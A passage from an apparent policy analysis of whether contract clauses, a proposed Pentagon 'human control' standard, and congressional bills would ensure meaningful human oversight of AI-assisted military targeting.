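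OpenAI's clause has the same gap. If a model lists a hundred buildings as targets and officers approve them all by reflex, the model has not directed an autonomous weapon. The part on "other high-stakes decisions" might apply, but only if some rule requires human approval. Even then, the officers' reflexive approval may satisfy that rule.

The main argument against DiNapoli's proposal is that control over such systems will be an illusion. He cites a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs by Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, who predicted that people will lack the time and mental capacity to assess the data independently of the machine. DiNapoli replies that a conductor does not have to play every instrument to control an orchestra. That is true, but a conductor can hear a wrong note, while an officer who receives a list of targets may have no independent way to notice a wrong target. Testing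 the software beforehand can show the officer how often it makes mistakes, but not which targets on the list are wrong.

Another objection is that the standard is too vague. DiNapoli sees its flexibility as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law. But courts gave the "reasonable person" standard much of its meaning by deciding cases, and they have far fewer opportunities to review how the military uses software to choose targets.

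The Pentagon could also adopt the proposed term and keep most of its current weapons and procedures, if DiNapoli is right that people can have meaningful control over a gun that shoots down incoming rockets even in its fully autonomous mode. DiNapoli's reason is that engineers programmed and tested the rules the gun follows. The change would still affect OpenAI's contract, because Pentagon policy would expressly require human control and the narrow reading would no longer hold. But the Pentagon could argue that thorough testing had provided that control, so a well-tested weapon was not acting "independently".

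### What could Congress change?

Congress could have a more lasting effect, since the Pentagon cannot rewrite a statute. If Congress required "human control" over a class of weapons, OpenAI's clause would plainly apply to that class. If it required "appropriate human judgment", the narrow reading would have a basis in statute as well as policy. A bill approved by a House committee would require the Pentagon to update its directive, which could also affect contracts that refer to Pentagon policy, even if the bill never mentions suppliers.

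The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions another proposal, a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such reports could help officials judge whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use, which was Anthropic's stated concern. But a duty to report would not determine what people must do before or during an attack.
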